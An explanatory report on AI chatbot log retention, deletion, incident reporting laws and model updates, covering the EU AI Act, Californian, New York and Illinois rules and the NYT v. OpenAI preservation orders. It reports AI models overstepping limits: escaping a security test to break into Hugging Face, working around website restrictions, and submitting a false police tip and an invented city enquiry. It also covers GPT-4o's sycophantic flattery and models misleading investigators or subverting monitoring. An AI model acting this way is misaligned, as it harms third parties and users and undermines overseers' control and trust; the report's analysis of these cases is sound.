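Article 12 of the EU AI Act (reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Like the other postponed high-risk rules, it takes effect in December 2027 at the earliest. The logs must help companies identify risks and monitor the system after release. The article lists minimum log contents, such as the start and end time of each use, only for remote biometric identification. For other systems, a company has to use its risk assessment and the system's purpose to work out what to record, as appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* explains.

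Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). This duty doesn't apply to chatbots that aren't high-risk, so most general assistants won't have it even after 2027.

A provider's marketing could make its system high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, especially foreseeable ones. Suppose the example provider advertises its assistant for "any task at work" and includes a sample prompt for ranking job applicants. Prohibiting recruitment use in the terms of service wouldn't be enough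 to avoid the high-risk classification, because the advertisement promotes that use.

The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. If the final text keeps this rule, providers of general assistants will have to either describe the same limits in all their materials or prepare to keep logs for six months. Those logs don't necessarily have to include conversations, because Article 12 concerns events, and an entry like the sample above records an event without its text.

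### The duty to delete

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose of processing it requires. Users can ask the company to erase their data, and it normally has a month to respond. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives users a similar right, but companies have 45 days to respond. It also bars companies from keeping data longer than reasonably necessary for the purposes they disclosed. Under both laws, the possibility that data might be needed later is a poor justification for keeping it.

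The CCPA and the GDPR both let a provider refuse to delete records it is legally obliged to keep. The CCPA's exception covers records that Adam's Law requires an operator to keep, but the GDPR's covers only obligations under EU or European national law. A provider that applied California's three-year rule to a teenager in Madrid would therefore need another justification, such as a likely legal claim. It's safer to limit the automatic three-year hold to users in California.

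### A design that satisfies both

A provider can reconcile these duties by quickly deleting most conversations from its logs and moving the few it must keep into a separate store.

By default, the log copy of a conversation expires after 30 days. Users control a separate copy, which appears in their chat history. In the logs, a random identifier replaces the account name, and a different system holds the table that links the two. Someone who steals only the logs doesn't get a list of names, though the text may still identify people who mention their school or employer. Such logs are still personal data under the GDPR because the provider can reverse the substitution.

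When an event triggers preservation, the software copies the relevant conversations into a separate store and records the reason and an expiry date. Only a few named employees can open that store, and the system logs each time they do. The software that collects training data has no access to it.

Providers also need to keep records of deletion. A conversation may exist in the main database, a search index, a backup and a supplier's logs, and the deletion system must get confirmation from each. Backups are the hardest to edit. One solution is to encrypt each user's conversations with a separate key, so that destroying the key makes every copy unreadable. Before destroying it, the provider must copy any conversations it has to preserve and encrypt them with a different key. To check that deletion works, testers can create an account, enter distinctive made-up text, delete the account and search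 every system for the text a month later.

Suppose that three weeks after the alert, the 15-year-old asks the provider to delete her account. The provider has preserved two of her 42 conversations, so it deletes the other 40, closes the account to further use, and tells her which records it is keeping, why, and until when. In September 2030 the software deletes the two conversations and the account, unless a lawsuit has extended the hold.

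### The New York Times v. OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied the newspaper's articles to train its models and that ChatGPT reproduced them. Stored conversations could be evidence of the copying. In January 2025 the news organisations suing OpenAI asked the court to order the company to preserve its logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order wholesale preservation but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted.

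Four months later OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do so without an order. Wang's (2025) *Order* of 13 May directed the company to preserve and segregate all output logs it would otherwise delete from then on, even where users requested deletion or "numerous privacy laws and regulations" required it. Three days later Wang denied OpenAI's request to reconsider.

OpenAI (2025) argued to District Judge Sidney Stein that the order forced it to abandon its commitment to let users control whether it kept their conversations, and also cited engineering difficulties and the GDPR. Dataconomy reported that Stein rejected these arguments and pointed out that OpenAI's own terms allowed it to keep data for legal reasons. OpenAI's commitment had always included that exception. In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, Lightcap (2025) wrote that OpenAI's policy was to delete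 data within 30 days unless it had to keep the data for legal or security reasons. Many users who deleted chats that summer probably did not know OpenAI was using the exception.

The order excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, and it didn't affect business customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI never stored their conversations. The software developer Simon Willison thought the order put OpenAI at a serious competitive disadvantage, since paying customers might move to a provider that could still follow its own retention terms. But any provider could receive a similar order.

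OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted data ended on 26 September 2025, after 136 days. The agreement described in MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) required the company to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The company also had to keep preserving the output of certain agreed accounts. OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could open the stored data.

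The dispute then moved to conversations that users had never deleted. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million of them with identifying details removed. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein upheld the order in January 2026, rejecting OpenAI's proposal to search for relevant conversations and produce only those. The sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded deleted and temporary chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs.

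On 9 July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI for its record-keeping. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began and kept deleting them after the May 2025 order. They also say that more than a million conversations chosen for the sample disappeared before OpenAI handed it over, so the company substituted others. OpenAI's first version of the sample contained 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation, and Wang called the data "unusable".

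OpenAI had told the court that it had no existing way to preserve only the conversations that referred to the plaintiffs' content. The plaintiffs' main accusation is that the company had already built tools to search large sets of conversations, and that it held 78 million conversations with identifying details removed. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that the logs contain substantial copying.

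OpenAI replied in August that the plaintiffs were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). The court doesn't appear to have ruled on the request. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that the company complied with the order to produce the 20 million conversations, and that Anthropic was willing to produce five million of its users' conversations in another case.

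A provider that can quickly find the conversations relevant to a case can offer the court a narrower alternative to preserving every conversation, which can protect the privacy of users who have nothing to do with the case. Providers should also promise only what they can deliver, for example "We delete chats within 30 days unless a law or court requires us to keep them." If a court suspends deletion, the provider should put a notice beside the delete button.

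### Why storage is the cheapest part

If each conversation and its log entries take up 10 kilobytes, the example provider's 100 million weekly conversations add up to one terabyte a week. If the provider keeps these records for 30 days, it stores about 4.3 terabytes at any time. That costs about $1,200 a year at 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month, a typical list price for standard cloud storage. Keeping them for three years would require 156 terabytes and cost about $43,000 a year.

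The other figures in the table rest on these assumptions:

- a searchable index costs 25 cents per gigabyte per month
- two engineers at $250,000 each maintain security and access controls
- three engineers spend six months building the deletion system
- staff handle 10,000 formal privacy requests a year at $10 each
- one lawsuit requires lawyers to read 20,000 conversations, at three minutes each and $200 an hour

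| First-year cost | 30-day retention | Three-year retention |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | $1,200 | $43,000 |
| Search | $13,000 | $468,000 |
| Security and access | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Deletion system | $375,000 | $375,000 |
| Privacy requests | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Legal review | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Total | $1.19 million | $1.69 million |

The three-year column gives the yearly cost once the store holds three years of records. With 30-day retention, storage is about 0.1% of the programme's total cost, and the whole programme costs 0.2% of revenue. The legal estimate could easily be too low, since OpenAI says it has spent "millions of dollars" on producing evidence in the Times case.

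Although storage is cheap, a provider takes a risk by keeping every conversation in case it proves useful. After three years it would hold 15.6 billion conversations instead of about 430 million, and a thief or an opposing lawyer could seek any of them. Adam's Law requires far fewer records. If the provider correctly alerts 20 Californian parents a week and preserves ten conversations each time, three years of these records take up about 310 megabytes.

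Storing the conversations covered by an order like Wang's would also be cheap. The example provider would accumulate about 19 terabytes over 136 days, and storage would cost roughly $450 a month by the end. The main expense would be changing every deletion process at short notice and protecting nearly two billion conversations that the provider had meant to erase.

### Zero retention, on-device models and other open questions

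Zero-retention agreements reduce what a supplier can leak or hand over, but they can also mean that nobody has a record of a conversation. Adam's Law requires operators to preserve "any record" of certain conversations but doesn't expressly require them to create one. An app company that rents a model under a zero-retention agreement and keeps no logs itself could therefore argue that it has nothing to preserve. But it would then struggle to prove to a court that its crisis protocol worked, and the supplier would have no records to help it. This problem doesn't arise for companies that offer a chatbot only to their own staff, because the act exempts them.

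The EU's six-month rule covers only logs under the provider's control. When a business customer runs a high-risk system on its own servers, the contract should therefore specify who keeps the logs and how the provider gets them after a failure.

Preserving conversations is harder when the model runs entirely on a phone, because the conversation may never reach the provider. A classifier on the phone could still detect danger and alert a parent, which would trigger the duty to preserve the conversation, but the only copy would be on a device that the child can wipe or lose. Uploading the conversation would satisfy the duty but break the privacy promise that probably attracted the family to the product. The provider could upload only the conversations that trigger an alert, encrypt them and explain this during setup. Adam's Law has no separate rule for on-device chatbots, so a provider that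 uploads nothing would be relying on an untested reading of "any record".

The act also doesn't specify when the three years begin. They might run from the conversation, from the alert or from the day the operator learns of the harm. Counting from the latest of these dates takes almost no extra storage, but it means the operator keeps a teenager's private conversations for longer.

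## Reporting incidents

Providers keep most of their records private, but they must report the most serious incidents to the authorities. California has required frontier developers to do this since January 2026, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027. The EU has separate rules, which can apply when a single person is harmed.

### Who must report what

In the text of SB 53 on AGORA, a critical safety incident is any of four events:

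- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

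Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The deception category excludes deceptive behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

New York and Illinois use the same definition, which is easy to misread. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* lists unauthorised access to weights as reportable but omits the injury condition. Under the act, a theft of weights that injures nobody doesn't fall into that category.

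| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public records requests |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Exempt from public records requests |
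| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Illinois, from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | State emergency agency and attorney general | Exempt from public records requests |
| All three states | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours from discovery | A suitable authority, such as the police | Depends on the authority |
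| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Authorities must protect confidential information |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from 2 December 2027) | Serious incident that the system caused or probably caused | 15 days at most; 10 after a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or disrupted critical infrastructure | National authority where the incident happened | Authorities must protect confidential information |

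The New York entries follow the New York State Senate text of the final act, and the Illinois entries follow the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed that bill on 7 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The bill gives no separate start date for incident reports, so the duty seems to begin when the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

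The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets no deadline in days for reporting a serious incident. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies sign voluntarily, gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

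All three states must also set up a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents, but officials only have to review developers' reports and may ignore the public's.

Adam's Law creates two more channels for reporting less extreme events. From 1 July 2027, an operator that allows children to use its chatbot must let third parties report incidents involving a child safety risk directly to it, according to the text on GovBuddy. A school counsellor who sees a worrying transcript on a pupil's phone could use this channel. By 1 January 2028, the attorney general must open a system for consumer complaints about companion chatbots. The act doesn't require an operator to answer a report, meet a deadline or pass anything to the state. A counsellor who gets no reply can complain to the attorney general, but only once that system opens.

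### From a signal to a report

The first sign of an incident may be a classifier's alert, a user's complaint, a security alarm or an email from a website owner. The provider should send all of these to one queue and have someone on duty at weekends, because a 72-hour reporting deadline that starts on Friday evening ends on Monday evening.

The person on duty first stops any continuing harm, for example by suspending an agent's internet access, and preserves the evidence. They stop the deletion of relevant logs and copy the model version, its instructions and the record of what an agent did on other systems. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws require reports but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. A developer could therefore file on time and still be unable to explain the incident a month later.

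Investigators should trust those records over the model's own account of its actions. Matias and Zhang (2026) warn in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reinforcement learning gives models incentives to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise the problem.

Next, staff judge how serious the event is. They need to know whether anyone is hurt or in danger, whether the fault is still active, how many users have the same version, and whether the model bypassed a control. If someone may die within hours, the person on duty should call the emergency services without waiting for a lawyer to review the case.

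A lawyer then works out which laws apply. This depends on whether the company trained the model, where the harm occurred and, from December 2027, whether the system is high-risk. If an app company uses a supplier's model, the duty to report under state law falls on the supplier, which may not know about the incident. Their contract should therefore require the app company to alert the supplier within a day.

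The report can be short. On the state forms, developers give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a plain description, and say whether the incident involved internal use of the model. They can amend a report later, so they don't have to finish investigating before they file. A developer that operates in all three states might as well report within 72 hours everywhere, since California's longer deadline doesn't apply in New York. Pozza and colleagues add that telling the police within 24 hours doesn't replace the 72-hour report to New York's office.

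After a provider reports an incident, engineers fix the fault, search the logs for other users it affected and test whether the fix holds. Someone should also tell the people who were harmed. The state reporting rules don't require this, but 42 attorneys general asked companies in December 2025 to notify users exposed to harmful replies. New York may later require more follow-up, because its new office can write rules on what developers must disclose after an incident.

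### When the clock starts

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it, but doesn't define "discovering". Suppose an alarm goes off on 1 March. On 2 March, an engineer realises from the logs that the company lost control of an agent and that someone was injured as a result. On 4 March, a committee decides that this was a critical safety incident. The deadline is 16 March if the alarm counts as discovery, 17 March if the engineer's realisation does, and 19 March if only the committee's decision does.

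New York's 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. If developers could choose between these tests, they could always wait for the committee's determination, and the second test would be pointless. The safe deadline is therefore 15:00 on Friday, based on reasonable belief, rather than 11:00 on Sunday, based on the determination. Illinois uses only the reasonable belief test, so its deadline is also 15:00 on Friday.

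The acts also don't specify whose knowledge counts, but a provider could borrow a standard from older reporting systems. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's rules for medical devices, a manufacturer generally becomes aware of a reportable event when any of its employees does. European data protection authorities treat a company as aware of a data breach once the company is reasonably certain that one has occurred, and they allow a short investigation first. A chatbot provider could count its reporting deadline from the time any employee has facts that make a critical safety incident reasonably likely, and log that time.

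A reporting deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident doesn't ensure prompt reporting if the company discovers it late. A developer that checks its agents' logs once a quarter could discover an incident 80 days after it happened and still report it on time. SB 53 limits this delay only indirectly, by requiring large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents, and to follow those frameworks.

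### Three cases

Suppose the example provider trains its own frontier model, offers it in Europe as well and has signed the code of practice.

In the first case, a 16-year-old seriously harms himself after months of long conversations in which the chatbot's safeguards failed. One injury is far below the level of a catastrophic risk. A lawyer might argue that the company lost control of its model because the chatbot behaved in ways its training should have prevented. The acts don't define loss of control, but that reading would make any ordinary safety failure that hurt someone a critical incident, which seems far from what the legislatures intended. From July 2027, if the boy lives in California, the provider will have to notify a parent where practicable and preserve the conversations, but it won't have to tell the state. If he lives in Madrid, his injury is serious harm to health, and the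 provider should report it to the AI Office within 15 days if the model contributed to it.

In the second case, a contractor copies the model's weights and disappears. Nobody is hurt, so no state requires a report. Under the code of practice, the theft of weights is a serious cybersecurity breach, which the provider must report within five days. If someone later uses the stolen copy to injure people, the theft becomes reportable in the United States too, but the provider may never find out because it receives no logs from a stolen copy.

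An earlier New York State Senate version of the act counted theft or escape of a model's weights as an incident even if no one was injured, as long as the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". It also counted a model autonomously doing something no user had requested. The legislature has since replaced that definition with California's.

In the third case, a user asks an agent to find a document on a city's website. The agent can't find it and sends an invented enquiry through an official form. No state requires a report unless the model also deceived its developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. The EU probably doesn't require one either, because the harm is too small. But the city's staff may spend hours on the enquiry, so as soon as the provider notices, it should tell them the enquiry was invented.

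| Event | Report to a US state | Report under the EU code | Who else should know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm after long chats | No | Within 15 days, or 10 if the user dies | A parent |
| Stolen weights, nobody hurt | No | Within 5 days | Anyone whose personal data was taken too |
| False enquiry to a city | No | Probably not | The city |

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Matias and Zhang write that the test had insufficient safeguards. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California nonetheless said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

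Under the law's definition, an intrusion that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage can qualify as a reportable incident only if the model deceived its own developer, so breaking into another company's computers isn't enough. A model that hid its actions from OpenAI's monitoring might have met part of the test, but the law would also have required evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk.

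OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but a month after the incident it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the state's framework to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should have signed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024.

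California may still have received some information about the incident. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. If OpenAI reassessed that risk after July, it had to include the results. The summaries are confidential, so the public can't check whether they mention the incident.

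Matias and Zhang report that after the OpenAI incident, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that had not come to light. Companies evidently find more incidents when they have a reason to look, and a reporting law with a very high threshold doesn't give them one.

### Anthropic's October disclosures

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

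In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported that month. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

SB 53 probably didn't require Anthropic to report this case, because nobody was injured and a false tip is weak evidence of catastrophic risk. Even if it had, the 15-day deadline would have started only when Anthropic discovered the tip. A faster report would have helped the Philadelphia police little, because reports under SB 53 go to an office in California. The police needed a message from Anthropic, and the company could have sent one sooner only by checking its agents' actions more often. For an agent with live internet access, a reasonable minimum would be a daily check of the forms it submitted against its assigned task.

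### How many reports the states have received

No official count of reported incidents appears to be public. Beginning on 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce yearly reports with anonymised totals. New York's first report is due from 1 January 2028 and Illinois's by 1 January 2029.

Anonymity will be difficult because SB 53 covers perhaps five to eight companies. If the California report mentions one loss-of-control incident with an injury, readers may be able to match it to a news story. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, so a cautious report could contain little more than the number of incidents. A total of zero could mean that there were no critical incidents, that companies missed them or that they decided the definition didn't apply.

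Officials can learn more by exchanging the full reports. California and Illinois may pass them to the federal government, and New York's office may share them with other government bodies. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes sharing them securely through an existing platform for financial regulators. New York is well placed to try this because its AI office is part of the state's financial regulator. Michigan and Massachusetts may also become recipients, since both have similar bills, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

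### What an incident team costs

We assume that the example provider receives 2,000 signals a week from complaints, security alarms, outside reports and staff. This excludes crisis alerts, which have their own reviewers. We also assume that one signal in 50 needs an investigation and one investigation in 20 needs a lawyer.

| Work | Volume | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| First check, 10 minutes each | 2,000 a week | $720,000 for nine staff at $80,000 |
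| Investigation, 8 hours each | 40 a week | $1.6 million for eight investigators at $200,000 |
| Legal review, 10 hours each | 2 a week | $208,000 at $200 an hour |
| Extra pay for nights and weekends | All year | $150,000 |
| Total | | $2.7 million |

That is about 0.45% of the provider's revenue. Writing ten reports a year, at 20 lawyer hours each, would add only $40,000. Most of the money goes toward investigating incidents, which a responsible company would have to do even if no law required a report. A frontier developer with $20 million in revenue has the same duty to report but would need a much smaller team, perhaps one investigator and an outside lawyer on call.

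### Whether more incidents should be reportable

In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the three states and considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. However, transparency about incidents is limited if the law leaves out events like the one at Hugging Face. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents, and that the state still has to decide how to triage it.

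Matias and Zhang want to change which systems the rules cover. They argue that a computing threshold can't account for agents, and that autonomy, tool use and the setting in which a system operates are better measures of risk. They also want reports from the whole supply chain, because the developer of a model with public weights can't observe what others do with it. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If someone released such a worm, the developer of the underlying model might not know until it was publicly reported.

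Broader reporting rules could produce more reports than officials can read. If California required the example provider to report each of its roughly 590,000 yearly crisis referrals in the state, reading them at 15 minutes each would take about 74 full-time officials for that company alone. The FDA receives more than two million medical-device reports a year and can't investigate each one in depth. A useful rule therefore has to require reports only for confirmed harm or a clear loss of control, because classifier alerts are far too common.

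Companies also worry that a report will become evidence against them. The exemptions from public records laws stop journalists and competitors from requesting a report, but they don't stop an injured person's lawyer from demanding the underlying facts from the company. Under the FDA's rules, a device report isn't necessarily an admission that the device caused harm. SB 53's reporting section has no such clause. New York's act at least preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible, according to IRMI, which publishes guidance on risk and insurance.

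Penalties encourage reporting, though unevenly. New York requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but IRMI's summary mentions fines only for large developers that fail to do so. Matias and Zhang think the act gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports cheaper to file and setting strong standards on conflicts of interest.

Privacy is a limited obstacle to reporting because a state can learn that a safeguard failed without reading a teenager's transcript. The date, the teenager's age bracket, the model version, the length of the conversation and a short description would usually be enough. Even these details might identify a child whose death was in the news, so the reports would still need to be confidential. The provider could keep the transcript in case an investigator obtains a court order.

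Medical-device law is a good model for deciding which incidents must be reported. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to, and malfunctions that would probably cause such harm if they happened again. They usually have 30 days, or five working days when they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. A similar rule for chatbots could cover deaths and serious self-harm that an operator already has to notify a parent about, plus any case in which a model enters another organisation's systems without permission. It would have covered the Hugging Face incident, but probably not the false tip in Philadelphia, because the website accepted tips from anyone and a direct message to the police would have been enough.

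## Changing, withdrawing and retiring models

After an incident, engineers usually fix the fault by changing the chatbot, and the change can itself trigger legal duties. Such changes include new model weights, a rewritten system prompt, a new filter, a longer memory or a new tool, and providers often make them every week. A safety test covers only the version tested, so its results may no longer apply after a few months of updates. Repeating every test after every update would be slow and expensive, so the laws are meant to separate minor updates from important ones, but they use different criteria.

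### When an update triggers new duties

Adam's Law requires a new child safety risk assessment before each substantial modification. According to the text on GovBuddy, a substantial modification is a new version, new release or other update that "materially changes its functionality or performance". An improvement can also be a material change, so the act, read literally, requires an operator to finish an assessment before releasing a filter that would make the chatbot much safer. It has no exception for emergencies. An operator can probably return to an older version without a new assessment if it assessed that version at the time.

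After 20 updates, none of them material on its own, a chatbot may also behave very differently from the version the operator assessed. The act doesn't specify which version to use for comparison. The last assessed version is the safer choice, because comparing each release only with the previous one would miss a gradual change.

An older California law, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), requires developers of generative AI systems to publish documentation about their training data. It also applies to each "substantial modification" of a system, and its definition of that term expressly includes the results of retraining and fine-tuning. Adam's Law doesn't mention either, but its phrase "other update" is broad enough to cover both.

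SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" frontier model but doesn't define the term. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, a large frontier developer must explain in its published framework how it decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new report. It can choose a lenient test, but it must then follow it. Smaller frontier developers don't have to explain how they decide.

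The EU treats a provider's changes to its own model differently from changes by an outsider. The European Commission (2025) counts everything a provider does to a general-purpose model after the main training run as part of the same model's life in its guidelines. An update therefore doesn't create a new model, but the provider must keep the documentation current and, if the model poses systemic risk, keep assessing that risk.

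A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If a supplier trained its model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, an app company would meet the test only if its own training used more than 10²⁵. Ordinary fine-tuning might use 10²¹, a ten-thousandth of that. If the app company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

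Even above the threshold, the new provider has to document only its own changes and training data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the new provider must notify the European Commission and assess the risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* says the guidelines aren't legally binding. The threshold is easy to apply but a poor measure of danger, because an app company can use very little computing power to train a model to stop refusing harmful requests.

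High-risk systems have a third test, which will apply from December 2027. A change is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original conformity assessment (the check a system must pass before sale) and the change affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* exempts changes that result from a system continuing to learn after release, if the provider determined and assessed them in advance. Adam's Law has no exemption for planned changes.

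This test is hard to apply to a general assistant. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains that such assistants have no conformity assessment to compare a change with. A company can also turn an assistant into a high-risk system without altering the model, for example by using it to build a tool that ranks job applicants. It is less clear who is responsible if an assistant with new tools starts doing such work when nobody chose it for that purpose. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidance on these questions.

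### Five updates compared

Suppose the example provider trains its own frontier model and makes five updates to its assistant, which is not a high-risk system.

| Update | Adam's Law (from July 2027) | SB 53 | EU model rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected typo in the system prompt | No new assessment | No report | Same model |
| Stricter self-harm filter | Assessment if many replies change | Probably no report | Same model |
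| Memory kept for a year instead of a month | Assessment if children can use it | Probably no report | Same model |
| Tool that makes purchases | Assessment, including financial harm | Depends on the developer's own test | Same model; review any systemic risk |
| New base model | Assessment | Report | New model if it comes from a new main training run |

SB 53 has little effect on changes to the filter, memory or tool, because it concerns the model and these are separate software. For children, these may be the most important changes. A lonely teenager who confides in a chatbot has a different companion if it remembers a year of what they tell it instead of a month, even though the model's weights are the same.

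The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its importance. If the prompt gives the crisis line as 989 instead of 988, correcting that digit could save someone's life, and the provider should release the correction immediately. Deleting the word "not" from an instruction is an equally small edit, but it could reverse a safeguard.

### Releasing an update in stages

A careful provider gives each release a number that identifies its full combination of components, such as model 4.2, teen prompt 31, filter 12, memory rules 5 and tool list 9. Without that record, engineers who find a fault on Friday can't tell which of the week's changes caused it or restore the earlier combination.

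Providers then run regression tests, which check whether the update has broken anything by repeating conversations that the previous version handled well. These tests must cover the model and prompt together, since a prompt written for one model may work badly with the next.

Before release, someone records the legal judgement on a single page. It lists what changed, which assessed version the team compared it with, how the tests came out, which laws might apply and who decided. Lawyers can approve some kinds of change in advance, such as corrected phone numbers, so that the team can release them when no lawyer is available.

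Next, the provider gives the update to a small share of users. At the example provider, 1% of users hold about a million conversations a week. If a failure normally happens in one conversation in 10,000 and the update doubles that rate, staff should see about 200 failures that week instead of 100, far more than chance would explain. If the failure normally happens once in a million conversations, they would see about two instead of one and learn almost nothing. With 10% of users, they would see about 20 instead of 10, which is much stronger evidence, but the update would also reach ten times as many people.

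Releasing an update to 1% of users still makes the chatbot available to users in California, so the provider must do the risk assessment first. The provider should also leave children out of the first stage. But the results for adults won't show how the update affects children, so the provider needs to release it to a small group of children before releasing it to the rest.

The team should decide beforehand which results would make it withdraw the update, and keep the old version ready to run. Returning to the old version may be difficult. If the new version saved memories in a new format, the old one may be unable to read them. The new version's bad replies also remain in users' chat histories, and the restored model will read them if a user continues the conversation.

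### OpenAI's sycophancy update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses with several reward signals and making high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also included changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably favoured agreeable answers.

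The update generally did well in automated tests of ability and behaviour before its release. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers objected that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the trial and released the update.

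By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from users' feedback and its own data that the model was not working as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid new faults. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

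OpenAI then changed its release process. It promised to let concerns about a model's personality, honesty or reliability block a release even when quantitative results were good, to add tests for sycophancy and to give more weight to expert testers. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates, and said it would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

The software developer Simon Willison found OpenAI's first statement thin, but in *2nd May 2025* he compared the later, longer one to a good report on a system outage (Willison, 2025). *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* points out that ChatGPT was already reinforcing some users' delusions before the update, which made this much worse. Restoring the old version therefore couldn't solve the whole problem.

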